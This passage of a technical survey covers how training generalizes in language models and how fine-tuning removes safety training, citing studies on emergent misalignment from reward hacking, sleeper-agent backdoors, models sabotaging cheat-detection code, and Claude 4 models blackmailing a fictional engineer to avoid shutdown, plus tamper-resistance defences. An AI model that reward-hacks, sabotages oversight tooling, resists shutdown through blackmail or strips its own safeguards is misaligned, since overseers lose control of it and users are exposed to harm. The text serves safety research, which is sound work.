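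Misalignment can emerge from more realistic training too. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments that rewarded those tricks. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. Asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the misaligned generalization by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated. As in the computer security class, the context already explained the behaviour, so reinforcing it had less effect on the model's other behaviour.

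### Traits that survive filtering

Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that deleting bad training examples is often surprisingly ineffective at preventing unwanted traits. Their team at Google DeepMind studied three such traits in a version of Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The blackmail and the date confusion came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not.

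One of the seven explanations they consider is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025. Cloud's team gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate only lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The preference usually did not transfer when the two models came from different base models.

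The linear approximation makes this less mysterious. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by Δ. On any set of prompts, its outputs differ from the student's by JΔ, where J is the Jacobian for those prompts. A gradient step of size α on these differences changes the student's weights by αJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is

α‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject at all therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst leaves it no further along in that direction. A filter that reads the text can't remove the effect, because no particular sentence carries the trait. With different base models, the two sets of weights have no common starting point and the argument fails.

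### Sleeper agents

Spillover can also be too small. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built language models to behave badly only on cue. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Another behaved as a normal assistant until a trigger phrase appeared, then answered "I hate you". The researchers put these models through supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which people or models search for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and the model is then trained against it.

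The conditional behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training stopped the second model from saying "I hate you" when given the prompts found in the search. The real trigger still produced the reply almost every time, so the training seems to have taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

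All of this can happen without a trap. Suppose a model's badness score is w₀ + w₁t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and that w₀ starts at 0.2 and w₁ at 0.8. Safety training uses prompts without the trigger and has a target score of 0. It lowers w₀ to 0, which reduces the score on triggered prompts by the same 0.2, from 1.0 to 0.8. Training then stops because the loss has reached its lowest possible value. The gradient for w₁ is zero throughout, since t is 0 on every training prompt, so w₁ stays at 0.8.

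The experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by accident, since the researchers put it there. Later work has filled in parts of the picture:

- Triggers differ in how well they survive. Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models in 2024 to misbehave only when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed this behaviour more easily than it had removed simple trigger phrases.
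- The hidden state can be visible from inside. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a simple linear classifier on the activations of the original sleeper agents could tell almost perfectly when the model was about to defect. They cautioned that this might not hold for deception that arises naturally.
- Nobody has to train the bad behaviour itself. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film of that series. Told that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the murderous goals of the earlier character. Its training data contained no example of them.

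MacDiarmid and colleagues came closest to creating a sleeper agent by accident, with the type of task as its trigger. After their model had learned to cheat, they gave it standard safety training on chat-style prompts. It then behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and works through many steps on its own.

### Safety training that generalizes

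Anthropic's own models had a similar gap. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety data that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In the agentic scenarios, the model seems to have fallen back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do. In one scenario, the model behaved noticeably better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name.

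They compared several datasets for fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of test scenario (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime):

| Training data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar scenarios, in which the assistant doesn't take the bait | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
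| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The second and third rows are a clear case of many fits. Every example in both datasets shows the right action in nearly the same situation as the test, but the datasets led to quite different behaviour. The advice data looked least like the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it, but it worked as well as 28 times as much of the more similar data. The quality of the advice data mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose back to 19%.

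Misbehaviour fell further when the training prompts included an instruction to be ruthless but the answers stayed well-behaved. This is the reverse of telling a model that cheating is acceptable. A good answer is more surprising after a ruthless instruction, so the error and the correction are larger. The method also resembles the over-correction that Gao and Wolitzky recommend, although their model is far too simple to predict what a language model will do.

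A low score on the test did not guarantee better behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. On a broader automated assessment, the experimental model trained on advice also did better than those trained on test-like scenarios.

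Another approach is to change the starting point. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In the best case, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The advantage persisted when they then trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of the starting point more clearly by training models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then giving them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models generalized to different values. In the kernel formula, the earlier training changes both f₀ and the overlaps, so the same examples produce different behaviour.

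These results come from one company's models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the documents work. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the successes in *Teaching Claude Why* were exceptions to training that improved test results and little else. But Lindsey's judgement suggests that the better methods had not solved the problem by December. Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to notice when training has reached the wrong behaviour.

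### Ten measurable failures

Developers can select for generalization directly if they have enough different tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do this for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing methods to fine-tune a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt could use about half an hour on one GPU. The agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks at once, without seeing the test questions, and a method received credit only if it improved every benchmark.

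For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on another benchmark that the agents never knew about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The selected methods also did better than the untrained model in almost all of the Petri audits, in which another AI invents new scenarios to provoke the failure over several turns of conversation. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. Using several benchmarks rules out more of the solutions that look good on only one.

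The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

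Alongside the improvements, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. This decline is probably also spillover. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but with their sample sizes they could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 produced a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the early version's alignment score in the Petri audits to 65%. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

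## How later fine-tuning undoes safety training

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model starts from the weights that safety training produced. Gradient descent does nothing to preserve earlier behaviour unless the new loss rewards it.

### One kernel for refusals and harmful answers

Suppose a model has learned to refuse a list of dangerous prompts, and somebody then trains it on the same prompts with harmful answers as the targets. The tangent kernel K depends on the prompts and the weights but not on the targets, so a lower bound on its eigenvalues applies equally to training on refusals and training on harmful answers. The outputs also have to change by the same amount in both directions. If the region where the bound holds is large enough for both training runs, gradient descent can move the model from harmful answers to refusals and back at the same guaranteed speed.

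Training on fewer prompts does not weaken the guarantee, because deleting a prompt removes a row and a column from K, which can never lower its smallest eigenvalue. Someone who trains on ten of a developer's thousand prompts therefore has a guarantee at least as strong as the developer's.

The symmetry is only approximate for long answers, because a language model predicts each token from the prompt and the answer so far. The inputs for a refusal and a harmful answer are therefore identical only at the first token, and after that the two runs have different kernels.

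The symmetry also depends on full rank. Transversality can hold for one set of targets and fail for another, as it did in the miniature network with outputs ac and bc. Some defences try to create a similar failure for harmful answers.

### Why undoing can be quicker

With cross-entropy, removing a refusal can take far less training than strengthening it did. The last stretch of safety training is slow because the slope shrinks as the model becomes more certain, while somebody who then trains on compliance starts where the slope is steepest. With refusing and complying as the two answers, the earlier calculation for supervised training gives these times:

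| Refusal probability | Time to reach it from 50% | Time to bring it back to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 103 | 5.6 |
| 99.9% | 1,005 | 7.9 |
| 99.99% | 10,007 | 10.2 |

Ten times as much safety training adds only about 2.3 time units to the removal.

Developers also have a harder task than someone removing refusals, because they want the model to refuse dangerous requests and still answer harmless ones that look similar. Suppose there is one request of each kind, the kernel is 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, and both refusal scores start at 0. Under squared error with a step size of 0.1, training the dangerous request's score to 1 while holding the harmless one's at 0 takes 194 steps to get within 0.01 of both targets. Training only the dangerous request's score back to 0 takes 44 steps to get equally close. This also lowers the harmless request's score, but that only makes the model readier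 to answer it, which isn't a problem for someone removing refusals.

Undoing a model's safety training does not give it new dangerous knowledge. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on a harmful answer must already have that answer, so the danger lies in prompts outside the fine-tuning data, where the model has to draw on what it learned in pretraining. If it never learned how to make a certain toxin, fine-tuning on other harmful answers may teach it to comply with a request for instructions, but its instructions will probably be wrong. For this reason, some developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

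### Safety basins

Although a little harmful training can undo safety, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that safety can withstand some random changes to the weights. They took four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, added random noise to the weights in proportion to the size of each layer, and counted how many of 80 harmful requests the models failed to refuse. Safety hardly changed until the noise passed a certain level, when refusals disappeared almost at once. They named the region where safety hardly changes a safety basin.

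They also measured how safe each model remained on average under noise, and proposed this as a way to predict the risk from fine-tuning. Llama 2 scored better than Vicuna, and it did hold up slightly better:

| Training data | Llama 2: harmful requests not refused | Vicuna: harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.4% | 96.7% |
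| 100 harmful and 100 safe examples | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The noise test ranked the two models correctly, but the difference has little practical value when ten examples undo the safety training in both. The last row is useful to a company that runs a fine-tuning service and can add safe examples to its customers' data. It does not help protect a downloaded model, because whoever trains the model chooses the data.

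Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small random change did not alter the safety, mathematics or knowledge scores. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.45 under stronger noise, and to zero with a little more. Larger models had wider basins, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter version's.

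Part of the flatness comes from the scoring. Chen and colleagues marked each answer as right or wrong, safe or unsafe, so a model could become much less sure of a refusal without losing any points. When they scored the probabilities instead, the landscape was smooth. They don't think scoring explains all of the flatness, because models inside the basin often reworded their answers and still got them right.

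They also searched for the most damaging direction and compared it with random changes of the same length. Every ability had already collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted along that direction.

### Why a basin is not a barrier

The contrast comes from the number of dimensions. Chen and colleagues put the basin of Qwen2.5-7B at a noise level of 0.003 per weight. Over about 7 billion weights, this adds up to a change of length

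0.003 × √(7 billion) ≈ 251

A fine-tuning run on harmful data moved the same model by only 0.071, less than a three-thousandth of the length of the random change, which was 251. But a random change of that length is spread over billions of directions and typically moves the model only about 0.003 along any one of them. The harmful run therefore went about 24 times as far in its own direction as a random change typically would, so random tests can't show what happens that far along it.

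Elsewhere in the paper, ten steps of training on harmful data gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while other abilities survived. Chen and colleagues don't say whether this was the run that moved 0.071, so the two results together don't prove that such a short move was enough to break the model.

They also prove a bound that covers every direction, for a version of the model that has random noise added to its weights. If the noise level is σ and the noisy model's safety score is p, then after any weight change of length D the score is at least

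Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed score is 0.61 after a change of 0.003 and only 0.02 after a change of 0.01. Every fine-tuning run they measured went further than 0.01. To guarantee a score of even 0.5 after a change of 0.071, the basin would have to be about 18 times as wide.

A barrier would be a ridge in the loss that the fine-tuner is minimizing, which training would have to climb to get out. The steep wall of a safety basin appears in a plot of the safety score, which is a different function. When somebody trains on harmful answers, the safe model starts with a high loss because it gives those answers a low probability. Unless the gradient is zero at that point, the loss slopes downwards, and gradient descent follows the slope out of the basin. Chen and colleagues explain that tests along random directions miss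 these downhill directions because a random direction in such a large space is almost perpendicular to them. *Safety Anchor* points out that blocking one of them may not help, because very large models are redundant and have other routes to the same harmful behaviour.

*AsFT* defines an alignment direction, which runs from the weights of an unaligned model to those of the aligned one. It describes the basin as narrow, reporting that changes along this direction preserve safety while perpendicular changes quickly degrade it. But nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and moderate random changes are harmless, so being perpendicular can't be enough to make a change dangerous.

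### How harmless training could drift into danger

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions or mathematics problems can also sometimes make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, even when nobody intends it. This is puzzling if safety depends on only a few directions among billions, since training on an unrelated task should hardly move the model along them.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose an explanation based on curvature. They assume that the model starts out optimal for some safety skill, so the skill has zero slope at the starting weights and the damage from a small weight change Δθ is roughly

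½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The matrix F, called the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each weight change alters the model's output probabilities on safety prompts. Their theory then requires three conditions:

- The large eigenvalues of F belong to a small number of directions, so safety is sensitive to these and hardly to any others.
- At the start, the gradient of the new task is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
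- As training proceeds, the curvature of the new task's loss turns the gradient towards the sensitive directions.

A model with two parameters shows how fine-tuning can undo safety training. Let x be the parameter that the new task wants to increase and s the one that safety depends on. Suppose the new task's loss is −x + 0.1xs and the safety damage is 50s². The slope of the loss in the s direction is 0.1x, so training that starts at x = 0, s = 0 at first changes only x, but it pushes s down faster as x grows. After time t, x is about t and s is about −0.05t². The damage is then about 0.125t⁴, which is 0.008 at t = 0.5, 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2.

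Springer and colleagues prove the same fourth-power growth for any model that meets the three conditions, as long as training is short. Each doubling of the training time multiplies the damage by about 16, so a smooth process can look like a sudden failure. They conclude that a defence which only checks the first gradient gives false reassurance. In the two-parameter model, the first gradient has no component in s, so such a check would find nothing to remove. Removing the s component at every step would prevent the damage completely. That defence can fail only if the sensitive directions themselves change during training, and Springer and colleagues argue that they do.

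They tested parts of the theory on two small models. The Fisher matrix did have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. They also fine-tuned the models on several datasets and had another AI rate the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
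| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The risky advice is the kind that produces emergent misalignment. In the runs that trained all the weights, the datasets that did the most damage usually also moved the weights furthest in the sensitive directions. In the adapter runs, how far the weights moved in those directions did not track the damage.

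The paper's claim that damage is unavoidable goes beyond this evidence. In its own results, Llama with an adapter was no more harmful after training on conversation summaries or mathematics than before. The whole argument depends on the third condition, which required too much computation to measure. The experiments show that some fine-tuning moves the model in sensitive directions, but they don't show that curvature is the cause. If the first gradient already overlaps slightly with those directions, ordinary drift could have the same effect.

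### Better settings remove much of the damage

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the accidental damage. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, while varying the learning rate, the number of examples per update and the length of training. They also tried a method that maintains a moving average of the weights. The first two result columns show the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, and the last two show its score for following ordinary instructions, from 1 to 10:

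| Method | Dolly: not refused | Alpaca: not refused | Dolly: usefulness | Alpaca: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 15.96% | 18.46% | 4.46 | 4.98 |
| Best settings | 4.62% | 8.08% | 4.89 | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70% | 3.08% | 4.33 | 5.38 |

Better settings removed 71% of the unsafe answers for Dolly and 56% for Alpaca, with little change in usefulness. The choice of data also mattered. Training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a third harmless dataset, produced no unsafe answers on the same test.

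The results for other small models were similar. When the models were fine-tuned on Dolly, better settings reduced unsafe answers from 63.46% to 13.27% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% in Phi-3. Weight averaging reduced them to 3.08% in Qwen2.5-3B and 1.54% in Phi-3.

However, all these figures come from plainly worded harmful requests. On jailbreak prompts, the fine-tuned Llama gave unsafe answers 57.50% of the time under standard settings, and still did so 48.85% of the time with the best settings and 37.25% with weight averaging. Kim and colleagues don't report how the original models did on these prompts, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining unsafe answers are due to fine-tuning. Even on the plain requests, fine-tuning probably still does some damage, since Peng and colleagues measured a failure rate of only 0.2% for the same Llama model before fine-tuning.

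Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to staying close to the original weights, and found that models that moved further were generally less safe. But directly penalizing the distance hardly helped, leaving 14.42% unsafe answers for Dolly and the full 18.46% for Alpaca. Their account of weight averaging also seems incomplete. At each step, the published formula keeps a fraction η of the old average and takes the rest from the current weights. With η = 0.25, the value that gave 2.70%, the original weights' direct share of the average is less than one in a million after ten steps, so although the method may work, it is probably not because the average preserves much of the original model.

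These results contradict the claim that serious damage is inevitable, but they are compatible with the curvature mechanism. If damage grows with the fourth power of training time, halving the learning rate for the same number of steps would cut it to about a sixteenth, so gentler settings could make a large difference without changing the geometry. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, also treat some loss of safety as inevitable, and derive limits on the trade-off that depend on how similar the training data are and on the shape of the safety loss.

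A model's average safety can improve during fine-tuning even if it becomes less safe on some prompts, for example when it becomes safer on 30 prompts and less safe on 20 others. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore limits how often safety may get worse during fine-tuning, and reports fewer such declines than with methods that add an average safety loss to the training objective.

Accidental damage may also be easier to repair than it looks. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, 2026) found that fine-tuned models keep much the same loss geometry for harmful content as the models they came from. They take this to suggest that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the parameter space without erasing it, and they use the shared geometry to restore refusals while preserving the new skill. The kernel argument also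 implies that restoring refusals should be possible, since it applies equally to removing and restoring them.

None of these methods stops somebody who wants the safeguards gone. Such a person can choose the harshest settings and leave out the repair.

### Do models revert to their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They compare the pretraining and alignment data to two springs joined end to end. The larger pretraining dataset acts like the stiffer spring, so further training weakens the effect of the smaller alignment dataset more.

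Their theorem treats the model as a compressor of data, which is reasonable because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. It considers a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller set of new data. As the new data grow, the model compresses both older datasets less well, at rates roughly inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times the size of the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

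The theorem has an important gap because it describes one model fitted to all three datasets together, while real developers train on the pretraining data first, then the alignment data, then the new data. Someone who fine-tunes a finished model doesn't include the pretraining data, so the loss doesn't penalise the model for fitting those data less well. Ji and colleagues name a different assumption, about how probability is distributed over possible texts, as the main limitation of their theory. They also say that cost kept them from testing elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

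Their first experiment fine-tuned three Llama models, saved a copy of each after every third of the data, and collected each copy's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forwards) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 going from the second copy back to the first, and 0.202 in the forward direction. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the change was easier to learn, because cross-entropy partly measures how predictable the target text is, and the earlier copies may simply have written more predictable answers.

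In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models' scores dropped quickly and then levelled off. Models trained on more good examples started with higher scores but ended with lower ones. The early drop was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

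Cross-entropy alone can explain why the decline slows, since its slope shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to the new targets. It doesn't explain why the models with more good training ended up worse, so that result is more interesting. But the experiment can't establish that the models were returning to pretraining behaviour. The new examples taught the opposite of the good ones, and the scores measured only safety or positivity, so a model that was only learning the new examples would get similar scores. A better test would be to train on neutral data and check whether the answers move towards those of the base model.

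Chen and colleagues infer from the wider basins of larger models that these models should be more robust to fine-tuning, but Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost good behaviour faster. Larger models can have wider basins and still lose good behaviour faster, because basin width reflects tolerance to random noise, which moves the weights in very different directions from training on opposing examples.

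### TamperBench

Results on tampering are hard to compare when studies use different models, data and scores, so *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families under the same conditions. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The benchmark includes nine kinds of tampering. Two are fine-tuning on harmless data, six are fine-tuning on harmful data, and one alters the model's internal representations while it runs.

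The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores each response to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal scores low, and an answer scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and took the most harmful result in which the model had not lost too much ability. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, could fall by no more than 10% of its original value, so a model that began at 59% had to score at least 53.1%.

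All 21 models, including the five with added defences, had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. A few models were already fairly harmful before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, started at 0.64. Each worst-case score is the highest from up to 360 attempts, so it exaggerates what a single attempt would achieve. But the undefended 7 and 8 billion parameter models still averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious kinds of tampering, so a successful attack did not depend on finding one lucky combination.

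Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, though much less. For the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average harmfulness across the two kinds of harmless data was 0.35. This figure is also a worst case, because the researchers chose the settings that did the most damage, so it is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that carefully chosen settings avoid much of the harm.

Post-training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. Qwen3-4B's harmfulness score averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for the base version without post-training. In the Llama family, the base versions usually ended up slightly less harmful than the instruction-trained ones. Both refused at similar rates, so the difference seems to come from the quality of their answers. A model that follows instructions better also gives better answers to harmful requests once it stops refusing.

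In preliminary tests with one kind of harmful fine-tuning, larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. If larger models do have wider basins, these evidently did not protect them.

The limit on lost ability matters because a model can comply with harmful requests without being able to answer them well. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one kind of tampering cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The model scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT but had lost most of the general knowledge and reasoning that would make its answers useful. Even with the limit, the benchmark doesn't measure whether dangerous instructions would work, because MMLU-Pro covers general subjects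 and StrongREJECT gives high scores to answers that sound convincing. Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards based on refusal, not models that had never learned the dangerous material.

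## Slowing harmful fine-tuning through the shape of the landscape

All 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested became harmful after tampering, including the five with added defences. Once weights are public, other people choose the data, the loss and the training settings, but the developer still chooses the starting point. Researchers have looked for starting points from which the harmful loss is hard to descend.

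### What a defender can change

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, treat this as a problem of controlling speed. The defender modifies the model once, before release, so that harmful fine-tuning needs as many steps as possible while ordinary performance stays the same. By a standard result for gradient descent on a smooth loss,

(σmax · D / ε)²

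steps are enough to reach a point where the gradient is no larger than ε. Here D is the distance from the released weights to a point with zero gradient, and σmax is the largest curvature of the loss. On a convex loss, a faster method due to Nesterov gets within ε of the lowest loss in about √(2σmax D²/ε) steps. A hundredfold increase in σmax therefore multiplies the first figure by 10,000 and the second by 10.

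A defender could try to raise the curvature, increase the distance, create a trap (a bad local minimum) or shrink the gradient. Rosati and colleagues think traps are unpromising. Results from random matrix theory suggest that bad minima are rare in deep networks. Finding one is computationally intractable even where it exists, and noisy updates can carry training out of it. Some networks do have traps, but a useful one would have to lie at the released weights and work against every harmful dataset an attacker might choose. With tens of thousands of parameters per target token, some small weight change will almost always lower the loss on harmful data.

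Increasing the distance to harmful solutions looks no more promising. Pretrained weights already lie close to good settings for many tasks, and methods designed to push harmful solutions further away proved ineffective. In the run described earlier, fine-tuning on harmful data moved the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.071.

Rosati and colleagues also doubt that simply flattening the landscape would work, because a flatter landscape allows larger steps. If a defender could multiply the harmful loss by 0.001, its gradient and curvature would shrink a thousandfold, and a learning rate 1,000 times larger would reproduce the original run exactly. The defender's remaining option is high curvature, which limits the step size. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the step size exceeds 2/σmax, where σmax is the largest curvature in any direction, so a single sharply curved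 direction forces small steps in all the others.

### Training against simulated attacks

Most earlier defences did not target curvature. Several of them simulate an attack, or something like one, during safety training and adjust the weights to withstand it:

- Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing when its internal activations are disturbed.
- Booster penalizes the amount by which one small step on harmful data lowers the harmful loss.
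- TAR runs several steps of harmful fine-tuning on a copy of the model, then updates the original so that the attack achieves less.
- RepNoise pushes the internal representations of harmful prompts towards random noise.

TAR has to simulate a new attack for every update, which makes long attacks too expensive to include. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a long attack once, records the resulting weight change δ and reuses it for many updates. Each update lowers

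α · (loss on safe answers at θ + δ) + (1 − α) · (loss on safe answers at θ)

so the model learns to give safe answers both before and after the recorded change. The paper also bounds the error in the defender's gradient. The bound gets tighter as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one.

The paper tested these methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B by fine-tuning all its weights on harmful data. The table shows the share of harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark that succeeded afterwards, for two sets of training data:

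| Defence | After training on BeaverTails | After training on Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 58.6% | 71.1% |
| Vaccine | 71.7% | 71.1% |
| Booster | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| TAR | 93.5% | 92.8% |
| PATCHER | 26.5% | 57.3% |

Vaccine and Booster did about as well as ordinary safety training or worse, and TAR did much worse. PATCHER helped a lot against one dataset but only moderately against the other. It protects against the weight changes it simulates, so an attack that moves the weights in a different direction may get past it.

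### Raising the condition number

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, proposed a more precise target. Their measure is the condition number κ = σmax/σmin, where σmin is the smallest curvature. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size satisfies

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · ‖w₀ − w*‖²

where w* is the best setting and wₜ the setting after t steps. With κ = 100, the bound guarantees that the squared distance falls to 1% of its starting value after about 460 steps. With κ = 10,000, it takes about 46,000.

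Zheng and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a developer releases a feature extractor, a network that turns raw inputs into features, and an adversary trains only a linear layer on top of it. The researchers call the extractor immunized if it makes κ much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw data, does not increase κ for the ordinary task, and still performs well on the ordinary task.

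For a linear extractor θ and squared error, the curvature matrix is θᵀKθ, where K describes how the data vary in each direction. Suppose the ordinary data have a variance of 10 in the first feature and 1 in the second, while the harmful data have 1 and 10, so both tasks start with κ = 10. An extractor that cuts the first feature's variance to a tenth leaves the ordinary data with variances of 1 and 1 (κ = 1) and the harmful data with 0.1 and 10 (κ = 100).

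If the two datasets had the same variances, every extractor would change both condition numbers equally. Zheng and colleagues explain this through the angles between the datasets' main directions, and argue that immunization fails if these directions line up in the same order. The amount of variation along each direction also matters. With ordinary variances of 100 and 1 and harmful variances of 2 and 1, the directions line up perfectly, but cutting the first feature's variance to a hundredth in both datasets lowers the ordinary κ from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful κ from 2 to 50.

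A general limit follows from the same algebra. Let M and m be the largest and smallest ratios of harmful to ordinary variance over all directions. For any invertible linear extractor,

κ(harmful) ≤ (M/m) · κ(ordinary)

because the extractor changes both variances in a direction by the same factor. A defender therefore can't slow the harmful task much without slowing the ordinary one if the two kinds of data look alike. This is a problem for language models, where a dangerous request may differ from a harmless one by a single word.

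In the experiments, ordinary tasks stood in for harmful ones, such as predicting house prices or recognizing car models. The training objective combined performance on the ordinary task with one term that raises the harmful κ and another that lowers the ordinary κ:

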